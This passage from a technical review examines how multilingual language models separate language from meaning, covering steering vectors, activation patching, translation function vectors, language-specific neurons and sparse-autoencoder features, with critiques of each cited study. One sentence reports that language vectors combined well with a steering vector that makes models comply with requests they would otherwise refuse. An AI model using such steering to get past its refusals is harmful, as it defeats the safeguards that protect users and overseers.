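In Llama, linear classifiers identify the language with over 99 per cent accuracy from layer 14 on, but adding their directions switched the language of only a third of the answers. This supports the suspicion, from the work on masked language models, that adding the direction that best separates two languages does not necessarily switch a model from one to the other.

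### Layers, strength and the loss of meaning

*CLaS-Bench* found that a strength of 1 was enough for a score above 80 at early layers of Llama, while a higher strength badly damaged the text. Later layers needed a higher strength. Around layer 20 of 32, a strength of 5 worked best, and the relevance of the answers remained stable. The paper suggests that later layers encode language in a more modular way.

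A simpler explanation is that an added vector of the same length has less effect at later layers. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that language shifts, measured before they are scaled to length 1, grow sharply with depth. An added vector of length 5 can therefore be much larger than the natural difference between two languages at layer 4 but well below it at layer 20.

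Kang and colleagues tested four candidate layers in each of four models and got the best overall results for language at the earliest, such as layer 6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. At the latest candidate, steering failed at every strength they tried. Sterz steered all the layers of Qwen and found that leaving out the first or second layer did the most harm, followed by leaving out layers 22 to 27. The studies therefore don't agree on a single best layer.

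Steering strengths are not comparable between models either. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used steered models to write training examples for classifiers in 11 languages. Llama models often produced repetitions or nothing at the upper end of a range from 1 to 4, whereas Gemma 2 models remained stable even at 100.

Large shifts made mBERT's output collapse in a similar way. In generation, a badly chosen word can also make the next one worse, because it becomes part of the context.

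At moderate strengths, the vectors seem to have preserved the content of Cegin's texts. Classifiers trained on text steered with language vectors had average F1 scores about two to three points higher than those trained on unsteered text from prompts without examples. If the vectors had erased the topic or sentiment that the prompts asked for, the texts would have carried the wrong labels and the scores should have fallen. But Cegin and colleagues used validation data to choose the strength for each language and task, which would have excluded most harmful strengths. The other studies also report results at strengths chosen because they worked well.

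Averages can also hide failures on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which covers steering in general, describes earlier experiments in which a vector had a strong effect on some inputs but no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on others.

### Vectors that change the answer and not its language

Two studies added language vectors in settings where the output language hardly mattered, and measured only whether the answers were correct. If these vectors encode only language, they should have a limited effect on content.

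Kirtane and Huang gave models worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. They added the language shift to the hidden states of the examples, the question or both. Adding it to the examples alone worked best on average, perhaps because this made them resemble the language of the question. The shift raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about five points on maths, from 61.4 to 64.3 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 65.8 to 68.6 per cent on simpler arithmetic problems.

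The steered answers also remained natural. Their perplexity under the unsteered model was only 0.9 per cent higher than that of ordinary answers. But random vectors also raised accuracy on the sentence task, to 63.4 per cent, which was about two-thirds of the gain from the steering vectors. Kirtane and Huang had tried many combinations of layer, strength and position on validation data, and with enough attempts even a random vector can help by chance.

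The results depended on the source of the parallel text. Shifts computed from FLORES sentences raised maths accuracy by one point instead of five, and lowered accuracy on the sentence task to 58.9 per cent, below the unsteered result. In the additive model, the shift from English to Thai is the same for every kind of text, so news-like sentences and test questions should give the same vector. This gap suggests that language and type of text may interact. The maths comparison is weaker evidence because both versions of each maths example contained the same English reasoning, but the sentence task had no such reasoning and showed a larger gap.

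Vectors sometimes carried over from one task to another. In Qwen 2.5 7B, vectors from the sentence task raised maths accuracy from 73.6 to 77.0 per cent, slightly more than vectors from the maths task did. But the maths vectors lowered accuracy on the sentence task.

Vectors from related languages helped only slightly on average, and their effects varied between language pairs. The Catalan vector raised accuracy in Galician from 64.3 to 71.4 per cent, close to the 73.8 per cent achieved with Galician's own vector, but the Galician vector did not raise accuracy in Catalan. Since the two vectors are nearly parallel, this difference is more likely to come from noise in a small test than from anything specific to Catalan.

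Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, tested whether language vectors also carry cultural information. Their questions were in English and were about everyday life in a particular region, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. Adding the vector of the region's language changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Some regions gained up to 1.5 points, and others lost accuracy.

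Random vectors had smaller effects, and Al Ghussin and colleagues take this as a sign that general disturbance does not fully explain the results. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because they averaged the random effects over four draws, and averaging alone roughly halves the spread. They also scaled the random vectors to length 1, but their formula for the language vectors does not include this scaling. The small average effect of the language vectors is consistent with their being mostly about language, though a multiple-choice test can't detect subtler changes of content.

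*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) looked for a separate vector for local culture. The culture vector overlapped with a vector towards English in shallow layers, and the two were closer to perpendicular in deeper layers.

### Adding a language vector to a behaviour vector

Suppose one vector makes a model answer in German and another makes it answer briefly. If language and style are separate parts of the hidden state, adding both vectors should produce a brief German answer, and neither should weaken the other's effect. Kang and colleagues tested this in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with nine target languages.

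The vectors were computed from hidden states at the last position before the model's reply. The language vectors came from FLORES, and the conciseness vector was the average difference between prompts with and without a phrase such as "Be concise". Each vector was added at the layer where it had worked best alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language, their relevance, and the reduction in length.

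Both vectors worked alone, but their combination generally scored below a prompt that asked for the same two things, and its scores varied considerably between languages. Language vectors worked better with a vector that made models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. That combination beat prompts on average in all four models.

Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry, conjecturing that vectors must be nearly orthogonal to combine well. The language and behaviour vectors were nearly orthogonal, except that language and conciseness overlapped slightly at later layers, mainly for languages that need more tokens. But unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal, and orthogonality doesn't guarantee that later layers will process the two vectors independently. The angle at any one layer is also only a rough guide, because the language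 vector passes through eight layers before the conciseness vector is added.

The length measure may have contributed to the poor result because it counts tokens, and the same answer takes more tokens in some languages than in others. If the unsteered answers used for comparison were in English, an equally brief answer in a language that needs more tokens would get a lower score.

Comparing steering with prompting also doesn't quite test separation, because prompts can fail too. A more direct test would measure how much the conciseness vector shortens English and German answers, each compared with answers in the same language without that vector. Equal reductions would mean that the language and conciseness vectors act independently.

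It would also need a stricter check of meaning. In one of the paper's successful examples, the question is how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is. The steered reply, in faulty German, translates roughly as "Vaccine protects against infections: no infection: no illness, no pain." It doesn't mention herd immunity.

Not every property is close to orthogonal to language. Cegin and colleagues also computed a vector for text quality as the difference between human writing and the same text translated into another language and back. In most of their languages, this vector had a strongly negative cosine with the language vector, especially in early layers. Adding such a quality vector therefore partly subtracts the language vector, though they interpret the negative cosine as a sign that quality is not tied to a specific language.

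### Why a successful switch proves less than it seems

A prompt that says "Answer in French" also changes the language and mostly keeps the meaning, but this doesn't prove that a model stores the two separately. An added vector may work similarly. It may reproduce the internal signal that the instruction would have created, which the remaining layers then use to write French, rather than turn each English hidden state into its French counterpart. Kang's vectors come from the position just before the reply, where one would expect such a signal.

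The vector may need to act only briefly. Suppose the first word of an answer has a 2 per cent chance of being French without the vector and a 75 per cent chance with it. Once a French word is in place, the next may be French 99 per cent of the time with or without the vector, because text in one language usually continues in that language. Adding the vector for a single word could then produce a page of French. Removing the vector after the first few words would show how much of the answer depends on it.

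A model whose concepts are all English could still get a perfect steering score. Its middle layers could work out the answer in a form specific to English, and its last layers could translate it whenever a "French" coordinate is high. Raising that coordinate would then give fluent French with the right content every time. Steering requires the choice of output language to be separate from the content, but it would work even if the content were in English rather than in a form shared by all languages.

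Steering therefore supports only the claim that the averaged activations contain a direction that influences which language the model writes, and that adding this direction at moderate strength usually leaves the topic of the answer unchanged. Testing whether the content is independent of language requires an experiment that changes the concept and the language separately inside the model.

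## Swapping hidden states between translation prompts

Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, can change the concept and the language separately. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save the hidden state at one token after one layer. They then run the model on a target prompt, replace the hidden state at a chosen token after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Suppose the source prompt is about a book and the target prompt is about a lemon. If the answer changes from "lemon" to "book", the copied hidden state carried the concept in a form that later layers could use.

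Dumas and colleagues patched hidden states between word-translation prompts, mainly in Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. Each prompt lists five words with their translations and ends with a sixth word and an opening quotation mark, so the next token should begin the translation. They scored each answer by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the concept's translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. For example, "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as French for "shop". They skipped pairs of concepts whose words could begin with the same token.

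### The output language comes before the concept

In the first experiment, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of a German word, and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token, the quotation mark, at one layer at a time. They did this for 200 pairs of prompts. If the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon", the typical results are:

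| Layer patched | Concept in the answer | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | book | Italian |

The boundaries are approximate, since the concept seems to arrive gradually over layers 16 to 20.

A quotation mark by itself contains no information about the concept or the output language, so attention has to bring that information from earlier tokens. The table shows at which layers this happens. Before layer 12, the copied hidden state contains neither the output language nor the concept, and copying it changes nothing. Between layers 12 and 16, it encodes that the answer should be in Italian but not yet the concept, so the model retrieves "lemon" from the target prompt. From layer 17 on, the copied state contains both.

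Dumas and colleagues tested the early layers with source prompts that paired random words in random languages, so there was no translation task to encode. Copying the last hidden state from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not lower the probability of the correct answer. Through layer 11, the hidden state seems to mark only where the answer should go.

The middle stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, perhaps because language and concept arrive at layers closer together in those models. The order depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues in which language and concept also arrived at different layers, but in the opposite order.

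The table lacks one combination, "book" in Chinese. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues patched a different token, the last token of the word to be translated. They overwrote its hidden state at a starting layer and every later layer, so that the prompt's last token would receive information about "book" whenever it attended to that word. The model then output the Chinese word for "book" when the starting layer was 15 or lower. With later starting layers, information about "lemon" had already reached the prompt's last token.

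Patching can change either the language or the concept alone, but this doesn't yet show that the two are separate parts of one hidden state. The first patch changes only the language because the concept hasn't reached the quotation mark yet. The second changes only the concept because the instruction to write Chinese comes from other tokens. Both results would also be possible if every hidden state for a word mixed concept and language inseparably.

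### Averaging a concept over several languages

Dumas and colleagues compare two hypotheses. If concept and language are independent, the model determines the output language, identifies the concept, and then produces the word for that concept in that language. If concept and language are always entangled, the model represents something like "the German word for book" and needs a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. Ten languages would then require 90 procedures, instead of ten ways of putting a concept into words, one for each language.

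To decide between them, they averaged the hidden states for one concept over five source prompts. The words to be translated were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They patched this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt at the word to be translated.

The additive model predicts what should happen. Averaging e(c,l) over five languages l₁ to l₅ gives

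m + k(c) + ⅕ Σ v(lᵢ) + ⅕ Σ r(c,lᵢ).

Averaging leaves the overall mean m and the concept component k(c) unchanged. If the five language vectors have the same length and are at right angles, their average is 1/√5, or about 0.45, times as long as each of them. The same applies to the remainders. The concept component is therefore larger relative to the language vector and remainder than it is in any single language, and the model should translate at least as well from the average. Under the entanglement hypothesis, Dumas and colleagues expect the five language-specific states to interfere with one another and make the translation worse.

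The probability of the right Chinese word was higher with the average of hidden states from several source prompts than with a hidden state from a single one. Averaging also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

Averaging over five different sets of examples for the same language pair did not help. Such an average reduces variation between contexts but keeps the whole language vector and any features specific to the word in that language. The benefit of averaging across languages must therefore come from reducing one of those two. If it comes from reducing the word-specific features, the improvement suggests that concept and language interact to some extent.

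A translation prompt needs only one word from the model, so Dumas and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for definitions. They patched in the averaged hidden state for a concept and let the model write a description in English, Chinese or French. They then used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning these descriptions were to BabelNet's definitions. The descriptions scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when prompted normally with the word. Averaging over several languages worked slightly better than using just one. Hidden states from translation prompts and definition prompts gave similar results. The averaged state evidently carries enough of the concept's meaning for the model to write several words about it, though a similarity score can miss factual errors in a definition.

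### What the averaging test leaves open

The average would also work in some models where every word has its own language-specific representation. Here is a toy example with four-number hidden states:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

No fixed language shift works here, because the shift is (−1, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, −1, 1) for "cat". Suppose the later layers score the Chinese word for dog by adding the first two numbers, and the Chinese word for cat by adding the last two. English dog, French dog and their average, (½, ½, 0, 0), then all score 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The entangled representations don't interfere when averaged, because each contributes half of the score for the same word.

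Real layers are not linear and might lose signals at half or a fifth of their usual strength, so the result is still evidence against entanglement, though not decisive. The geometric evidence strengthens the case. With 101 concepts and 135 languages, the concept components would hold less than 1 per cent of the variance if a model gave every word its own orthogonal vector. Mathewson measured 45 per cent for single words in NLLB-200, although that is a translation encoder and not one of the models Dumas and colleagues patched.

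Another weakness is that one of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer. Part of the average therefore came from the word the model had to produce, and copying a word is easier than translating it. Leaving Chinese out of the average would avoid this problem.

The average also still contains language information. In the first toy grid from the introduction, averaging English dog and French dog gives (2, 0, 0), where the language coordinate cancels exactly because the grid has only those two languages. An average over five languages out of dozens leaves the mean of their five language vectors, and m contains whatever all the languages share. This leftover may not disrupt the later layers.

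The averaging test can show that languages share a representation of a concept, but not whether that representation is closer to one language than to the others. A model whose concepts are all English would pass, because all five hidden states would be close to English "book", and so would their average. Such a model would also pass a steering test.

Ordinary text also wouldn't produce an averaged hidden state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their natural range. In its constructed examples, such states activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, yet the output still seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Averaging worked in several models and two tasks, which makes a misleading result of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out.

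Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words, such as "book" and "lemon". They acknowledge that complex concepts may behave differently, and so may concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) studied negation, which can't be pictured. It extracted a direction for negation from prompts that translate English into Vietnamese, French or Chinese. In six models, the directions for the three target languages had cosines of 0.99 or higher with one another. But the source language was always English, so much of this agreement may come from similar English text.

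### Where the improvement comes from

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeated the averaging test with stricter controls in *When Meanings Meet* (2026). They used 398 nouns, including abstract and rare ones, and required the model to produce the whole word. They also excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. For a French-to-English prompt, the average covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages.

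Körner and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, patching in the average gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones. This already held early in training, and they conclude that the shared representation emerges early and is then refined. The last tenth of training used text translated into several languages at once, whereas earlier parallel text had mostly paired other languages with English. Ordinary translation improved during this phase, especially for languages with less data, such as Estonian and Finnish.

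Native speakers then examined the patched outputs and found that some of the apparent gains came from resolving ambiguities. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model chose "avocado", while the patched model chose "attorney", the answer in the dataset. French "tour" can mean "tower", but the model copied it into English as "tour" until the patch supplied the other languages' words for "tower".

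Averaging over languages helps in such cases because the other languages outweigh the ambiguity in one. Suppose the hidden state for French "avocat" is an equal mixture of lawyer and avocado, and four other languages have a separate word for lawyer. The average over the five languages is then 90 per cent lawyer. An average over five French contexts would stay at 50 per cent if none of them made the sense clear. This matches what Dumas and colleagues found when they averaged over contexts in one language pair.

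The patch therefore specifies which sense to translate, which the French word alone did not. This doesn't make the model better at translating, and a higher score than in an unpatched run is not extra evidence for language-neutral concepts. The evidence for them is that the model can use the average at all. Patching may even reduce accuracy in a way that the clearer sense makes up for, because when the source and target prompts had the same language pair, the patched model was no more accurate than the unpatched one, and sometimes less.

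In the most useful control, Körner and colleagues took hidden states from prompts that only copy English words, such as "curtain" to "curtain", and patched them into the translation prompts. For English answers, this worked slightly better than the multilingual average early in training. For Chinese and Russian answers, it worked about as well as the average or worse. Hidden states from one language can thus work nearly as well as an average over many. One would expect this if the languages share a representation, and also if that representation is close to English.

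How much better the English hidden states work than the average depends on the training data. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on English text with some foreign-language text included by accident, the English hidden states generally worked better. In EuroLLM and Apertus 8B, which were trained on multilingual data, the gap was much smaller.

When patching failed, native speakers judged more of the answers partly correct, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than completely wrong. Patching failed most often on rare words. For French and Spanish, the patched model translated the rarest words less accurately than the unpatched model did, so the evidence for a shared representation is weaker for rare words than for common nouns.

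### Patching between separately trained models

Languages might share a representation because one model had to learn them all with the same parameters. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested whether such joint training is necessary by comparing models that had each learned only one language. They used the Goldfish family, small models with the same architecture but separate parameters, vocabularies and training texts.

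Two such models have no reason to use the same coordinates. If one stores the difference between dog and cat in its first number, the other may spread it over hundreds. So Zhou and colleagues looked for a rotation that turns the hidden states of one model into those of the other. They put the hidden states for a set of English sentences into the rows of a matrix X and those for the translations into Y, and chose the matrix W that minimises

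‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I.

The constraint allows W to rotate or reflect the hidden states but not stretch them, so it preserves the distances between English sentences. For sentences not used to fit W, the nearest hidden state in the other language belonged to the correct translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. The two models therefore place sentences at similar distances from one another.

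To test whether the second model can use the rotated hidden states, Zhou and colleagues gave the models sentences like "The capital of France is". They took the English model's hidden state for one country, rotated it, and patched it into the German model as it processed a sentence about another country. The probability of the first country's capital rose in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for patches from the German model itself and about half for random patches. Across the five languages they tested, the rotated patches raised this probability in 66 to 85 per cent of cases.

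These figures count any rise in probability, however small, so the German model didn't necessarily name the new capital 85 per cent of the time. For each language, Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer that best separated the rotated patches from the controls, which makes the results look somewhat better. But the rotation still worked on single country names, even though they had fitted it to whole sentences from other kinds of text.

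Without the rotation, the patches did worse than chance. This conflicts with *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, which reports that patching unrotated hidden states from one Goldfish model into another steered the second model's predictions in the right direction. The result with the rotation is easier to explain because it requires only that texts in different languages describe much the same world. For unrotated patches to work, the models would need something else in common, perhaps the same random starting parameters.

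A fixed language shift works only if the two languages' representations have the same shape and the same orientation. Separately trained models seem to develop the same shape on their own, but they need a rotation to match their orientations. Dumas and colleagues copied hidden states from a German word to a French one inside Llama 2 without any rotation, so joint training had already given the languages much of the same orientation.

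### Whether the instruction to translate depends on the language

The patched word supplies the concept, but the examples in the prompt tell the model to translate it. That instruction could be specific to a pair of languages even if the concepts are not. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested this with function vectors, which carry a task. Adding one to the hidden states makes a model more likely to do the task without any examples. They computed the vector for English–French translation as follows:

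1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of English words and their French translations, and average the output of each attention head.
2. Run it on prompts where the French words are shuffled among the examples, so that they no longer match the English ones. Replace the output of one head at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct translation rises.
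3. Add up the average outputs of the heads that raise it most. The sum is the function vector.

They computed similar vectors for German and Spanish in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then added each vector to prompts without examples, using 120 English words with known translations in ten languages. On average, the correct translation moved up the model's ranking in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, although each vector came from a single European target language. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

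A vector that favoured foreign words of any kind could also produce this result, but the words that gained most were often translations, so this vector does seem to encode translation. Its effect varies widely across languages. For "password", Llama 3.2 3B raised the probability of Spanish "contraseña" by 0.214 and those of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations by about 0.005 or less. Laiyk and colleagues note that a better rank may matter little in practice, since a word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still very unlikely to be output.

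The method also makes a language-neutral vector more likely. Shuffling the French words destroys their match with the English words but leaves the examples in French, so a head that only signals that the output should be French does much the same in both kinds of prompt and is unlikely to be selected. The method instead selects heads that encode the match between words, which may well be the same for every language. Six to eight of the top ten heads were in fact common to all the translation directions compared.

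*Translation Heads* studies whole-sentence translation and avoids this bias by using two kinds of corrupted prompt. In one, the examples are correct translations into a mixture of languages, which removes information about the target language. The other pairs each source sentence with an unrelated sentence in the right language, which removes the match in meaning. The two kinds of prompt identify largely different heads. In Gemma 3 12B, adding vectors from about 1 per cent of the heads of each kind made the model translate roughly as well as an explicit instruction did.

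Combining the language vector from one translation direction with the meaning vector from another still made the model translate into the first direction's target language, with little loss of quality. Meaning vectors from different directions mostly had cosine similarities between 0.7 and 0.9, while language vectors were similar mainly when they shared a target language. Wolof was an exception in both respects, probably because the model is weak in it. For the other languages, the instruction to translate seems to have separate parts for preserving the meaning and setting the output language.

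*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the heads with the most influence on correct translations also strongly affect whether a model writes grammatically in a single language. When Laiyk and colleagues removed the translation direction from the hidden states, scores on general tests changed by at most one or two points. But most of those tests are multiple-choice, so they might not show damage to a model's grammar.

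*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested whether the language signal depends on the concept, using models that answer questions about images. The source and target prompts ask about different images in different languages. Copying the output of the heads that carry language from the source prompt to the target prompt made the model name the object in the target image in the source's language 87.6 per cent of the time. Replacing that output with the average for the source's language worked almost as well, at 85.2 per cent. A fixed vector for each language therefore accounts for nearly all of these heads' effect, as the additive model predicts.

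In the same study, adding a direction for a different noun before the language heads acted usually made the model give that noun in the language of the question. Adding it afterwards made the model give the English word in 69 per cent of cases and the translated word in only 4 per cent. The shared concept may thus be closer to English than to other languages, although a direction computed from English words would favour English anyway.

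## The coordinates, neurons and features that carry language

A language vector can have thousands of numbers, and information about the language could be spread across all of them or confined to a few. Researchers have looked for this information in single coordinates of the hidden state, in the neurons that write to the hidden state, and in features, which are directions that a separate network learns to pick out.

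### Overwriting a tenth of the coordinates

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) tests whether a small set of coordinates controls the output language. The method needs only about 50 sentences in the target language, for example French:

1. Run the model on the sentences and average the hidden states, once at a middle layer and once at the final layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and pick the 400 coordinates with the largest absolute differences. In Llama 2 7B, this is about a tenth of the 4,096 coordinates.
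3. While the model processes an English prompt, overwrite these coordinates at one layer with their final-layer French averages, multiplied by a scale α. Leave the other coordinates alone.

The first two steps assume that the middle layer has not yet turned the content into French. A second version avoids this assumption by comparing the final-layer averages of English sentences and their French translations.

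The test prompts asked for a translation "into a target language" without naming one. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by their BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Llama 2 7B scored 16.63 with overwritten coordinates. The paper's text reports scores of 7.76 and 15.14 for two methods that alter neurons, but its table gives 7.56 and 15.80. By either set of figures, overwriting coordinates scored only slightly higher than the better of these methods, which comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

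The coordinate method changes the language more often than the neuron method, but it seems to damage the meaning more. Spanish allows the fairest comparison, because both methods produced Spanish at least 98 per cent of the time. For Spanish, BLEU was 17.3 with overwritten coordinates and 20.8 with altered neurons.

In a preliminary test of the second version, overwriting more coordinates raised the score, from 13.62 with 50 coordinates to 14.91 with 100 and 15.80 with 400. The model wrote in the right language more often as the number grew, but BLEU fell. This fall suggests that many of the 400 coordinates also help to represent meaning, since overwriting coordinates that held only language would leave the meaning intact.

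This is weaker evidence against separation than it may seem, because language and meaning can have separate directions that don't line up with the coordinates. Here is a grid with two-number hidden states:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| cat | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |

The additive model holds exactly here, so adding the language shift (−2, −2) to each English word gives its French counterpart. The French mean is (−1, −1). Overwriting the first number with −1 gives (−1, 0) for English dog and (−1, 2) for English cat. On average this moves the words halfway to French, but it also erases one of the two numbers that distinguish them. Overwriting both numbers moves both words to the French mean, which erases the difference between dog and cat.

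Elhage and colleagues explain that nothing in a transformer's design gives the individual coordinates of a hidden state a special role, so there is little reason to expect some coordinates to carry only language. If language and meaning separate cleanly along directions that don't line up with the coordinates, we would expect a trade-off between controlling language through individual coordinates and preserving meaning.

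The lists of coordinates overlap between languages. In Llama 2 7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400, French and Spanish share 152, and French and Japanese share 88. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39. Some of this overlap may have little to do with language, because a coordinate that changes in the late layers regardless of the text would appear on every list. The two versions of the method agree on 78 per cent of the coordinates when each picks 50, but on only 45 per cent when each picks 400, so the longer lists probably include many coordinates that are not about language.

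### Neurons that respond to a few languages

A neuron is more clearly a unit of the model than a coordinate is, because it performs its own small computation. It takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, passes the sum through a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the hidden state.

Tang and colleagues ran several models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero in each language. They rescaled these frequencies so that they sum to 1. If pₖ is the rescaled frequency for language k, the neuron's activation entropy is

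−Σ pₖ log pₖ.

With seven languages, the entropy is 1.95 for a neuron that is equally active in all of them, 0.69 for one equally active in two and silent in the rest, and zero for one active in only one. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that were rarely active in any language.

A neuron can be called language-specific even if several languages share it, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) adds that the selection of these neurons depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that responds to every Romance language would look specific to French if French were the only Romance language in the set.

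Tang and colleagues tested what the neurons do by setting their activations to zero in Llama 2 70B and having GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings in four languages.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
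| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |

The rating for each language was lowest when its own neurons were switched off. But switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating almost as much as switching off the French ones. Chinese and Japanese also share about a quarter of their neurons.

A low rating doesn't show whether the model lost the language or the meaning. One example suggests it mainly lost the language. The prompt, in Simplified Chinese, told the model to describe its emotions and the view as a climber on the summit of Everest. With the Simplified Chinese neurons turned off, the model still described a climber's excitement, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

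Most of these neurons are near the two ends of the network. In Llama 2 70B, the second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. The hidden states of a sentence and its translation are most similar in the middle layers, which fits the idea that the first layers convert words into a form shared across languages and the last ones convert the result back into words.

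The switch from Simplified to Traditional characters suggests that some of the neurons respond to script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by converting text in other scripts to the Latin alphabet. In Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi in its own script and the same sentences in Latin letters activated almost entirely different sets of language neurons. Across languages, the two sets usually shared less than 30 per cent of their combined neurons. The neurons for romanised text hardly overlapped with those for English either. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect than romanising it.

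Larger models also showed little overlap in neurons between scripts, although they could translate romanised text fairly well. The neurons that the entropy method finds therefore can't be a general marker for Hindi. They seem to depend largely on the form of the text, and the model can evidently reach the meaning through either set of neurons.

Some neurons control the output language. When Verma and colleagues took the neurons that responded only to Hindi in its own script and replaced their activations with the averages for English, the model wrote fluent English instead of Hindi. Doing the same to neurons that responded to both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5 per cent.

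### Features for individual languages

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them by rewriting each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each dⱼ is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and fⱼ is that direction's strength for this token, which is zero for most features. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to reproduce the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it can replace those neurons. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use to trace computations, a feature can also contribute to the reconstructed output of every later layer.

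If a model stores language separately, we would expect it to have a feature that is active throughout French text and almost nowhere else. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for such features in Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 sentences per language. For each language, they listed the features active in every sentence, but most of these responded to things like punctuation and whitespace. To remove them, they generated sequences of random tokens and dropped every feature that was also active in all of those sequences, which left fewer than five features per language.

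In the five languages examined most closely, the top feature for each language barely activated on text in the other four. Removing the directions of a language's top two features from the hidden states made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on the others. This removal is far more selective than the erasure that turned XLM-R's predictions into gibberish. But the experiment doesn't test whether the meaning survives, because a model that predicted the right words in English would also do badly on French text.

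Language features also appear to play a part when a model switches language by mistake. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tracked a feature for Chinese in cases where a model unexpectedly began to write Chinese, and found that the feature's input rose before the first Chinese token. Subtracting the feature's direction from the hidden state just before the switch made such switches less common, while subtracting the direction for an irrelevant language had almost no effect. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studied the same kind of error and found small groups of neurons that maintain the intended language, and a separate process that represents meaning.

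The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its training text as well as on the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in whether their training text was English or multilingual. In Gemma 2 9B, language vectors built from the multilingual autoencoders gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries. The gains in Llama 3.1 8B were smaller. Training on mostly English text may be one reason the sparse autoencoder did so poorly in *CLaS-Bench*.

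The same paper proposes using the correlations between all the language vectors at each layer to choose the layer for steering. It defines f as the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It treats f as a measure of how much the languages share and 1 − f as a measure of how distinct they are, and it picks layers where the two are about equal.

That interpretation of f is questionable. The paper defines each language vector as the mean of one language minus the mean of all the others. These vectors can't all point in similar directions, because their suitably weighted sum is zero. A high f might instead reflect one large contrast between two groups of languages. The rule could still find good layers for steering, but we could infer less from it about shared meaning.

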